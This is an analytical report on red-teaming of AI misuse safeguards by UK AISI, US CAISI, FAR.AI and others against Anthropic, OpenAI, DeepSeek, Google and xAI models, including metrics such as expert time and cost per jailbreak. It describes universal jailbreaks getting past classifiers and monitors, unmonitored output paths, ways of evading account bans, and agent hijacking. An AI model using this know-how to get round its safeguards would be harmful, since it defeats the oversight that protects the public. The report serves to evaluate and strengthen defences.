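Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that repairs that adjust the existing classifiers often take 1 to 10 days, while those that need a new technique or architecture take weeks to months.

The standard way to patch a reported jailbreak is to have a language model write many variations on it and then retrain the classifier on them. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from previous red-teaming, which it split into an earlier and a later half. After it trained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it in the product could take days.

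The patch also increased wrongful blocks on a set of harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this. A larger limitation is that both halves of the data came from the same programme, so the result is better evidence about close variants of a known attack than about new kinds of attack.

If an answer is harmful only in light of its question, a classifier that reads only the answer must either let it through or block every harmless text that looks the same. The developer has to change what the classifier reads, because more training or dozens of patches would not give it the missing information.

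The universal jailbreak in the second class seems to have exposed a flaw of this sort. Anthropic wrote that it restructured the safeguards to address the underlying class of weakness instead of patching the one exploit. CyberScoop reported that the jailbreak was so severe that Anthropic chose to restructure its "entire safeguard architecture", but Anthropic did not give severity as its reason. The severity of a flaw does not necessarily determine whether a patch is enough or the whole design has to change.

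Anthropic did not describe the new architecture. The exchange classifier is a plausible candidate, since it was designed to deal with disguised requests and answers, and Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes for red-teaming various versions of their system. However, they say their own further testing found the weaknesses that this classifier addresses, so the connection is still a guess.

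### The figures that Anthropic left out

The September post does not report the hours worked, the total number of findings, the success rates or which institute found what. It also doesn't link the five classes to particular versions or separate the discoveries made before release from those made after it. The missing hours are the most serious gap because, as in 2024, readers cannot tell how much effort the attacks required.

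The institutes did not fill the gaps. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited the center's research and evaluations, done in partnership with UK AISI, with concrete security improvements. Both NIST and UK AISI referred readers to the companies' own posts for the details, so the public learned what the two government bodies had found from the company whose product they had tested.

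Anthropic's ASL-3 reports of May 2025 do not include the missing figures either. The numbers in the Deployment Safeguards Report come from other tests. In one, the classifiers that Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that combined known jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology questions. That score is excellent for known attacks, but it is weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle unknown ones. For outside tests of those classifiers, the report refers only to "external partners", and it mentions "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" from the bounty and other red-teaming. The published report is redacted, so Anthropic may well have the figures.

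According to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), both institutes tested Opus 4 before its release as part of the assessment behind the ASL-3 protections. That testing may have covered only the model's capabilities and not the classifiers. In the Opus 4.1 system card, Anthropic said that the new model was too similar to Opus 4 for its policy to require new evaluations, and that its safeguards team had run an abridged set of tests. This made the institutes' work on the Opus 4.1 classifiers an especially valuable outside check, and it is a loss that the results have not been published.

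There is good reason to keep the details of a working attack secret, but publishing the number of successful attacks and the hours needed to find them shows how strong a defence is without revealing how to defeat it. Anthropic's researchers publish such figures for paid outside testers. For example, Cunningham and colleagues reported that four jailbreaks got a model protected by the previous generation of classifiers to answer every test question, and that these took an average of 27 hours to find.

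### Repeated failure or successful testing

The September post can be read as a list of failures. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it believed its measures made Opus 4 robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Yet government testers found several universal jailbreaks during the collaboration, and they identified some weaknesses only after release. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the redesigned two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

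Anthropic presents the same events as a success. It gave the testers prototypes to break, then fixed the weaknesses they found. It wrote in May that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect", and it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By that standard, finding a jailbreak is normal, and its importance depends on how much effort it took, how long it lasts and how useful its answers are.

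An Anthropic trial provides some evidence that a jailbroken model is less useful to novices than a model without safeguards. The company gave 24 people with no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, another also had a helpful-only model, and the third had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group got an extra day because of technical problems but still did no better than the internet-only group. The group with the helpful-only model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that the result applies to other jailbreaks.

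Cunningham and colleagues measured how much the damage varies between attacks. Opus 4 scored 74.2% on the hardest part of GPQA, the set of science questions that UK AISI had used in 2024, but 32.3% under one attack that could evade the classifiers and 49% under another. In 2024, the attack that defeated Claude's refusal training lowered the model's score by only half a percentage point. Getting past classifiers seems to require heavier disguise, which makes the answers worse. But two attacks are a small sample, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers can find others that do less damage.

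Anthropic's reading is the better one for the prototypes, since a prototype that breaks in testing has served its purpose. It is harder to accept for the versions that customers used. Anthropic would need to show that each round of repairs made the next universal jailbreak take more expert hours to find, and the September post does not report those hours from one version to the next. Anthropic's statement that the institutes "materially improved the security of our systems" is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

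## OpenAI's biological safeguards in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

UK AISI red-teamed OpenAI's safeguards during the same months of 2025, and OpenAI published more of the results than Anthropic did. The work on biological misuse began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent on 17 July and GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the teams worked together. OpenAI published the counts of successful attacks in the two products' system cards, which are reports that developers release with a model to describe its capabilities, risks and safeguards.

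### Defences against persistent probing

ChatGPT agent carries out tasks for a user by browsing the web, running programs and reading the user's connected accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It was the first OpenAI release with this classification. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached this level and called the decision precautionary. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) thought releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

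OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5's reasoning model, mainly to prepare for more capable updates, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the precaution but thought that several open questions would determine whether OpenAI's framework could prevent misuse.

OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, so its main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks.

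OpenAI sorts biological content into three groups. It trained its models to refuse to help with weaponization, which has hardly any legitimate use. The models may discuss high-risk dual-use topics, such as modifying a virus, only in general terms, because detailed guidance could help someone build a weapon as well as do vaccine research. They may give ordinary scientific explanations freely.

Two monitors check whether the main model follows these rules. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to the second monitor, a reasoning model that works out in writing which group an answer belongs to and whether the user may see it. The monitors check user messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Because the classifier looks for biology, a question about a chemical weapon may well get past both monitors, leaving other defences to stop it, even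 though the High classification also covers chemistry.

OpenAI published test scores for each layer:

- On difficult prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs, refusal training alone led to an acceptable answer 87.9% of the time in ChatGPT agent and 92.1% in GPT-5's reasoning model.
- The fast classifier caught 96% of biology-related content.
- The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples in its test set, and about 35% of its alarms were false.

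The last test was deliberately hard, with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so the monitor probably misses less in ordinary traffic. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more dangerous answers. It reused both monitors for GPT-5 without repeating these tests.

OpenAI backs up the monitors with account enforcement. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, scan conversations to find users trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI bans those users, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may report extreme cases to the police.

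GPT-5 complicated this because OpenAI also sold it through its API, which it had not done before with a model it classed as High in biology. An API account often belongs to a developer whose product has thousands of users. If a request for help with a weapon comes through that account, OpenAI may not know whether the developer or a user is responsible. It therefore introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI ban one person without cutting off the whole product. Developers did not have to use the identifier from the start, but OpenAI planned to recommend it after repeated harmful requests and could withdraw access from developers who declined.

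### Attack, repair and retest

OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse, and prototypes of its safeguards. It also let the testers read its monitor models' written reasoning. During testing, it switched off account bans and selected safeguards so that the testers could attack one component at a time without losing their accounts.

Most of this resembles what Anthropic provided, but the monitors' written reasoning gives testers more information than Anthropic's live classifier scores. Suppose the detective-novel chatbot has such a monitor, and it blocks an essay about the gardener. A tester who sees only a score of 0.8 knows that the essay looked suspicious, but not why. The written reasoning might show that the problem was the arrest in the fourth paragraph and that everything before it was acceptable. A model's written reasoning may not fully explain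 its verdict, but it gives the tester a much better idea of what to try next.

The UK AISI team included experts in attacking AI systems and experts in biosecurity. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week, and OpenAI's engineers joined to work on specific problems. OpenAI built special test configurations in response to what UK AISI found.

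Retesting is essential because a fix may block only the exact attack the testers reported. Testing only once, before release, would have revealed the weaknesses but not whether the fixes worked.

### A jailbreak past every layer

The first rounds used o3, an earlier OpenAI model, with earlier defences. Over four rounds of attacks and fixes, UK AISI found seven universal attacks, which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had patched all seven by the time it published the agent's system card, and planned to give UK AISI the updated system for further testing.

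Three weeks later, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusal training without making it less capable. The monitor flagged the answers from most of them, but one jailbreak got past every layer of the biological safeguards. OpenAI wrote that this one "is being patched", so it released GPT-5 knowing about the jailbreak and before it had finished the fix. Its September post does not mention what happened to that jailbreak.

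OpenAI had fixed seven universal attacks, but the same testers soon found another, which shows the limits of those fixes. Finding it may have taken much more effort, which would be progress, but OpenAI did not publish how many hours the testers spent.

UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned single components or the product's configuration, so not all of them can have described universal jailbreaks that defeated the whole system. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further on particular weaknesses. For the training, it tested the monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found by hand and with automated tools.

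The configuration flaws let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. More training would not have helped, since even a perfect classifier cannot block text that never reaches it. Suppose the publisher of the detective novel adds a button that emails a finished essay to the reader, but doesn't connect the button to the output classifier. Readers can then learn who the murderer is from an emailed essay, even though the classifier's test scores are unchanged.

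Testing a classifier on a fixed set of examples cannot find such a flaw, because testers give the classifier every example directly. Someone has to use the finished product and follow the text through it. OpenAI called this end-to-end testing especially beneficial, and it is probably more important for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent exchanges text with many tools. One such flaw remained when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Users could sometimes briefly see prohibited information in the agent's displayed steps, even if the monitor later blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought this material was unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

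Both cards also list US CAISI among the testers of these safeguards, but they report no separate results from it.

### The other testers' results

OpenAI published several results from non-government testers, which give some idea of how unusual UK AISI's findings were. These testers included FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research organisation, and participants who attacked the model on an online testing platform run by the company Gray Swan.

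| Testers | Product | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | ChatGPT agent | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks |
| 16 red teamers with relevant PhDs | ChatGPT agent | Not reported | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | GPT-5 | Not reported | Several model-level jailbreaks, one past every layer |
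| 19 red teamers with biology PhDs | GPT-5 API | About 380 hours | 46 potential jailbreaks, three with practically useful content |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 API | 80 hours | Several partial vulnerabilities and one possible full bypass with poor answers |
| Gray Swan participants | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreak reports in six groups |

The 19 biologists needed about eight hours for each jailbreak they reported, but about 127 hours for each of the three that produced specific information OpenAI considered useful for weapons work. OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked all three. The company also checked 60 of the Gray Swan attacks and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading mistakes.

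These checks are encouraging, but they cover only the original attacks, not versions adapted to the monitor. UK AISI's attacks are stronger evidence of how the monitors handle adapted attacks because its testers knew how the monitors worked and looked for ways past them.

FAR.AI came closest to the UK result on GPT-5. It found a possible full bypass, but using it severely reduced the quality of the answers, whereas OpenAI counted UK AISI's jailbreak among those that left the model's capabilities intact. Better access, more time or greater skill could each explain the difference, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI still judged GPT-5's new safeguards stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3.

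OpenAI's September post also mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in three safeguard campaigns. The GPT-5 system card gives what seems to be the same figure as the total for all external red-teaming, which also covered violent attack planning and hijacking the model with hidden instructions. The time spent on biology was probably much less.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also tested whether people without biology training could get dangerous help. Contractors with backgrounds in other technical subjects answered long quizzes about two biological agents, once with ordinary resources such as search engines and once with ChatGPT agent as well. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. Each group had 33 to 48 people, which was enough to rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

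The trial is weak evidence about a jailbroken system because the contractors tested what a novice could get out of the protected product. Unlike Anthropic in its novice trial, OpenAI does not mention giving anyone an expert's jailbreak. A novice with a leaked universal jailbreak might get far more out of the product.

### Whether bans would stop a real attacker

OpenAI based its case for releasing GPT-5 with an unpatched jailbreak on moderation flags, the records a monitor creates when it finds something suspicious. The company believed that anyone who developed the jailbreak on an ordinary account would have set off many flags and eventually lost the account.

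OpenAI reports that, by the end of the collaboration, UK AISI similarly thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack that evaded the whole system now took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. OpenAI writes in its post that monitoring would probably flag a malicious user who tried this, and that a ban would eventually follow. It is unclear from the wording whether UK AISI endorsed the conclusion about bans or OpenAI added it. UK AISI's own short statement gives no results.

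The argument has a sensible basis, since developing a complicated jailbreak takes many failed attempts, and each one can be flagged. In the Gray Swan test, the system blocked red teamers once every four messages on average. At that rate, an attack that took 2,000 messages to develop would cause about 500 blocks, far more than a biology student is likely to cause by accident. Automated attacks can trigger even more flags. The Star reported that UK AISI's red team sent thousands of automated prompts to one unnamed system before the attack succeeded.

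OpenAI also has some evidence that its enforcement works. During testing of ChatGPT agent, it sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal review process. OpenAI says every red teamer active in those two days ended up in the queue for high-risk cases, and that staff reviewed and banned their accounts.

That is a good result, but the red teamers had little reason to hide. OpenAI did not report how long the bans took or how many innocent users ended up in the same queue. Speed matters because an automated attack can send thousands of messages in a few hours, so a ban the next morning may be too late to keep the attacker from finishing the jailbreak. It could still prevent the attacker from using the jailbreak over the weeks or months that OpenAI thinks making a weapon would take, provided the attacker cannot open another account.

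#### How hard it is to replace an account

How much account bans slow an attacker depends on how long it takes to open a new account. In an example with invented figures, an attack sets off 500 flags and OpenAI bans an account after 20, so the attacker needs 25 accounts. If each takes ten minutes to open, the bans add about four hours of work. If identity checks raise that to two days per account, the bans add 50 days.

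*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that takes account bans into consideration. Three of its six authors worked at UK AISI, including Xander Davies, who leads its red team. The paper describes a hypothetical developer that checks customers' identities to make it hard for banned users to open new accounts. One red team attacks the safeguards with bans turned off. The developer tells its members whenever they would have been banned and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks, and the developer uses the results to set the size of the penalty.

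OpenAI says it has measures against repeat offenders and may require identity or payment information from API customers, but it did not publish how long a banned person would need to regain access. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its bans are closer to the four-hour case or the 50-day case.

#### What switching off the bans did to the test

Switching the bans off made sense because UK AISI's job was to find as many weaknesses as possible, and waiting for new accounts would have wasted its time. Clymer and colleagues explain that a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks and gets more erratic results.

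UK AISI did not test whether bans would have stopped its attacks. Its attacks bear on this question only through the number of flags they set off, which could overstate or understate how likely a real attacker is to be banned. UK AISI had inside information that should have reduced its failed attempts, so an outsider using the same methods would probably set off more flags. But a tester who cannot be banned may have no reason to avoid flags, while a real attacker would have good reason to work slowly, use several accounts and abandon methods that draw attention. OpenAI does not say whether flags counted against UK AISI's testers, as Clymer and colleagues recommend.

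#### Attacks developed somewhere else

The argument also assumes that the attacker develops the jailbreak on OpenAI's own service, where OpenAI could detect the attempts. Someone could instead develop it on another model, such as one with public weights, and use only the finished version on ChatGPT. This would often fail because the other model would not have OpenAI's monitors. But attacks can carry over between systems. The seven that UK AISI first found on o3 also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, although the two systems were closely related.

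It is even easier to get the jailbreak from someone else. Its creator may lose many accounts while developing it, but a first-time buyer has a clean record. If the jailbreak evades every monitor, the buyer's messages won't trigger live flags either. To account for this risk, Clymer and colleagues have their imaginary developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice could afford the price.

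OpenAI says that its later review of conversations can catch harmful answers that the live monitors miss. It also has a bounty and watches social media for leaked jailbreaks. However, it has not published a test of whether the later review catches jailbreaks that evade the live monitors. This gap is important because enforcement depends largely on detection, so bans add no protection against an attack that evades both the monitors and the review. OpenAI reports that FAR.AI had a related worry about ChatGPT agent, whose defences relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could be a single point of failure.

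Bans are therefore likely to stop an inexperienced person who tries to develop a jailbreak on one personal account, which is a large part of the threat OpenAI describes. They offer much weaker protection against a patient attacker with many accounts, and the least against someone who gets a working jailbreak from a more skilled person. The "sophisticated techniques" also won't always remain out of reach. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress.

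### US CAISI's test of a hijacked agent

OpenAI's September post also describes a July 2025 test in which US CAISI examined whether an outsider could hijack ChatGPT agent while it was working for a user. The test was unrelated to biological weapons, and the user was the potential victim rather than the attacker.

US CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and built an attack that worked about half the time. It reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

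The argument about bans does not apply here, because banning the account would punish the victim and leave the attacker free to target someone else. The one-day repair is also a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI can fix its misuse safeguards, because it closed only two specific security holes. The work on biological misuse took months of repeated attacks and repairs, and one universal jailbreak had still not been fixed when GPT-5 came out.

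## Every system bypassed: the UK institute's record and its measure of expert time

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described what UK AISI had found in their safeguards, but neither published how many hours the testers had needed. UK AISI released a few such figures on 18 December 2025, in the safeguards chapter of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, without naming the models. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

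According to the chapter, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but one model had taken about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as a model released six months earlier.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The 40-fold figure comes from two tests on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended categories. In each test, the AI Security Institute recorded the expert time to jailbreak, the working time a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak. The first model took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, and the testers had to develop a new attack. The two attacks performed about equally well.

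The institute links the progress to extra layers of defence that several companies added. Its examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Companies also put more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly.

UK AISI says its universal jailbreaks reliably extract prohibited information nearly as accurate as what an unprotected model of similar capability would give. It published no accuracy scores for this claim, and its comparison of the two models measures only compliance. The two attacks that Anthropic's researchers measured on Claude Opus 4 degraded its answers much more than UK AISI's claim implies. UK AISI may have found attacks that do less damage, but outsiders cannot check.

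UK AISI planned to publish regular editions of the report, but its list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, contains no second edition. The figures therefore still describe models released by October 2025. The closest later figure comes from The Star, which reported in May 2026 that the team spent about six hours getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is similar to the earlier time, although the test may have concerned a different category of misuse.

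### Why both findings are true

The record of universal jailbreaks shows whether the testers eventually succeeded, and expert time measures how much effort that took. A locksmith who opens one safe in ten minutes and another in seven hours has opened both, but the second took him 42 times as long.

A patient team can bypass weak and strong defences alike, so a perfect record is limited evidence of how strong the defences were. The record would be more informative if UK AISI had published how many systems' safeguards it tested and how long its longest search took. The institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by then, but that total includes models it tested only for capabilities. The record is still strong evidence that none of the tested developers' safeguards could keep out skilled attackers with time and good access.

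The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that every system remained vulnerable but that "huge strides are being made". Davies, who leads the red team, also saw progress, but he thought the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. He expected attacks to become more complex as defences improved. His judgement fits the institute's results better, because only some companies made large gains, mostly against biological misuse.

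### Uneven protection

Davies gave rough times for two other comparisons, which show how much the answer depends on the model and the request.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

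The AI Security Institute attributes most of the difference between providers to how much each company had invested in building and testing its defences. Companies also choose which of their systems get the most advanced safeguards, so a company's best result does not necessarily apply to all its products. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

The difference between categories is even larger, about 30-fold within a single model, partly because some classifiers cover only one category. Coverage was also uneven within categories, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

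This helps explain why public evidence about jailbreaks is so confusing. Davies described how a model can look very robust in its system card, yet people post offensive output from it on social media soon after release. Both can be accurate if the card covers weapons and the posts involve an area the developer defended less.

#### Models with public weights

Attacks on open-weight models, whose users can strip out the safeguards, took about as little time as attacks on the least protected closed models or categories. Developers can try to prevent this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In its December report, the institute called the early evidence for this approach promising but uncertain. In October 2026 it reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, though further training could undo it.

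Open models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The AI Security Institute (AISI) put the general lag between closed and open models at four to eight months. In 2026, AISI found that two leading open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the lag stays that short, even perfect safeguards on the best closed models would delay general access to a given capability by less than a year.

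The institute still thinks the delay is valuable. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious people being able to use it cheaply. During that time, governments can strengthen their rules and society can prepare, for example by using the same models to find and fix software weaknesses.

#### Capability and robustness

Davies recalled that when he entered the field, people thought models might eventually understand a situation well enough to resist manipulation. To test whether smarter models are harder to fool, the institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition it had run with Gray Swan.

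More capable models were slightly more robust, but the relationship was weak. A straight-line relationship with capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and other factors, including each company's defences, accounted for the rest.

GPQA is only one measure of capability, and Davies called it flawed. The competition's attacks also differed from the long searches behind the expert times. The result is therefore weak evidence of the relationship's exact size, but it fits the other comparisons. Capability alone cannot explain why a single model's protection varied about 30-fold between categories.

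A more capable model can help an attacker, because it may understand disguised text that its monitor cannot. A developer who upgrades the model but not the monitor may therefore make the whole system less secure.

### The limits of expert time

Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. Several problems make the 40-fold figure hard to interpret.

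UK AISI did not name the two models, so readers don't know whether the same company made both. In Davies's figures, recent models from different providers differed about ten-fold. If the two models came from different companies, some of the 40-fold difference may therefore reflect an existing gap between them rather than six months of progress. Two successive versions of one product would have made a much better comparison.

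Luck is another problem, because a tester may hit on a successful idea in the first hour or the fortieth. If discoveries came at random and at a constant rate, a single seven-hour search would be compatible with an average search time of anywhere from about 2.3 to 136 hours (90% confidence interval). Real searches are less random, since testers learn from their failures, but one search still reveals little about the average. The institute did not publish how many searches or testers were behind each figure.

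The two times also cover different kinds of work. On the first model, the testers used an attack that somebody else had already developed, and the 10 minutes do not include that person's time. On the second, they had to develop one themselves. A developer could cause much of this increase by blocking publicly known attacks, even if its defences against new ones had hardly improved. If the seven-hour attack leaked after release and the developer did not fix the weakness, the next person might need only 10 minutes.

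The testers' growing skill biases the comparison in the other direction. Davies's team might have needed much longer than seven hours to bypass the 2025 model with the skills it had a year earlier, so the 40-fold figure could understate how much the defence had improved. Correcting for this would require the same testers to attack an old model again with their new methods, or a fresh team to attack both the old model and the new one.

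The measured time also excludes the expert's years of practice. A jailbreak that takes a professional red-teamer seven hours to develop could take a biology student weeks, and some novices would never succeed. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer, but it has not published a measurement. The novice's time often matters more for misuse risk, unless the novice can get a jailbreak from an expert.

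Automation makes working hours a less complete measure. A tester may spend an hour setting up a program that then runs all weekend, which could count as one hour or fifty. In February 2026 AISI published research on an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools improve, defenders may learn more from the cost of computing and the number of flagged messages than from the tester's working time.

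Finally, the system the institute tested may not have been the public one. It sometimes tested systems before release or tested versions with different safeguards. Testers may also work with account bans switched off, as they did at OpenAI.

These problems make the number 40 unreliable as a rate of progress, but the gap between minutes and hours is still informative. Anyone who could find the public attack could use it on the system that took minutes to bypass, while even specialists had to invent a new attack for the one that took hours.

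### A fixed jailbreak against DeepSeek

US CAISI measured the unevenness differently in September 2025, when it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

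This test used the same attack on every model and measured compliance, whereas UK AISI let its testers try any attack and measured how long they took. A fixed attack is quicker to run and lets models be compared more directly. But a low score may show only that the attack doesn't suit that model, as in the 2024 test of Claude. Weeks earlier, UK AISI had found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's biological safeguards, so the 8% score cannot mean that the American models were secure against skilled attackers.

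The 94% figure is more conclusive. A common jailbreak worked on almost every request, so a better attack could not have raised the score much.

How the center ran the models affects what the gap means. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the center ran the models from local copies of their weights, not through the developers' services. That is plausible for the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, which anyone can download, but it can hardly be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish those weights. If the center did run the DeepSeek models locally, the test left out any filters that DeepSeek may use on its own website, while the closed American models may have had some of their developers' filters in place.

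That is a fair test of what someone with a downloaded copy can do, but a less fair test of DeepSeek's own service. The 94% figure is also weak evidence of how hard DeepSeek's engineers had tried to protect users of that service.

The choice of American models also affects the conclusion. All four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had spent months improving their safeguards with government testers. The center did not include models from Google, xAI or Meta. NIST nevertheless presented the results as a comparison between nations, and its announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying "American AI dominates". The jailbreak test supports the narrower conclusion that DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak with that technique than models from two well-defended American companies.

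The figures are also dated. When the center evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 in 2026, NIST listed nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. These measure capability, so they do not show whether DeepSeek had improved its refusals since R1-0528.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that had tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 for OpenAI, published a comparison in July 2026 that includes two American companies missing from the DeepSeek evaluation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on one flagship model each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in five domains of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

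FAR.AI's basic search needed little skill once the team had built the software. The software combined known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks and tried them on each model. FAR.AI then tried another 500 attacks that experts had put together from the same techniques.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
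|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |

The two figures of over $14,000 in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower bounds. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 0.3%. The lower bound is what an attacker would probably have to spend if universal jailbreaks exist at that rate, the highest the data allow. If they are rarer, the cost would be higher, and if none of the combinations works, the search would never succeed.

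Expert guidance made attacks on the weaker models much more effective. More than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks on Grok were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The experts did not design their attacks for a particular model, so these results may understate how vulnerable Grok and Gemini were. Timm and colleagues also found that experts mostly succeeded in domains where random search had already done well. Low-effort automated testing could therefore have shown the developers where their defences were weakest.

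The launch post overstates one result when it claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked across every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that worked in at least one domain, and most of the jailbreaks from random search worked in only one. An attacker who needed help in several domains might have to pay for several searches.

The leaderboard's results are consistent with UK AISI's record, even though FAR.AI failed to break two of the models. FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which skilled testers use. Its "none" means that a large set of accessible, fixed attacks failed. OpenAI may also have had an advantage because FAR.AI had been reporting weaknesses to it since 2025, though that would not explain Claude's result.

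Dollar cost and expert time are both flawed measures because they leave out earlier work. FAR.AI's prices apply to someone who already has its software, and anyone else would first have to build something similar. According to the launch post, the estimates are still low-end measures of vulnerability because they are based on an attacker who makes little effort and does not learn from what works.

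FAR.AI also tested some earlier models and found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. The 10 biological jailbreaks found with expert guidance in Grok 4.3 were gone in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had similar or greater numbers of jailbreaks in the other four domains. This supports UK AISI's finding that safeguards improve where a developer works on them, not simply with each new model.

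OpenAI and Anthropic did well in both the DeepSeek test and the leaderboard, but a cheap, largely undirected search could break models from two other leading American developers. The main division was therefore not between American and Chinese companies. An attacker whom Claude refuses can switch to one of those two developers' breakable models if it is capable enough for the task.

### From effort to risk

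None of these measures shows how much harm a safeguard prevents. Seven hours of expert work might deter almost everyone or hardly anyone. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, asks developers to argue that their evidence meets a stated requirement, but does not specify how to estimate risk from red-team results. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues proposed one way to do this in an example safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

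The imaginary developer follows the five steps of the principles, ending with the safety case itself. It requires that the AI assistant add no more than a certain amount of expected harm through one route, such as novices trying to make a particular weapon.

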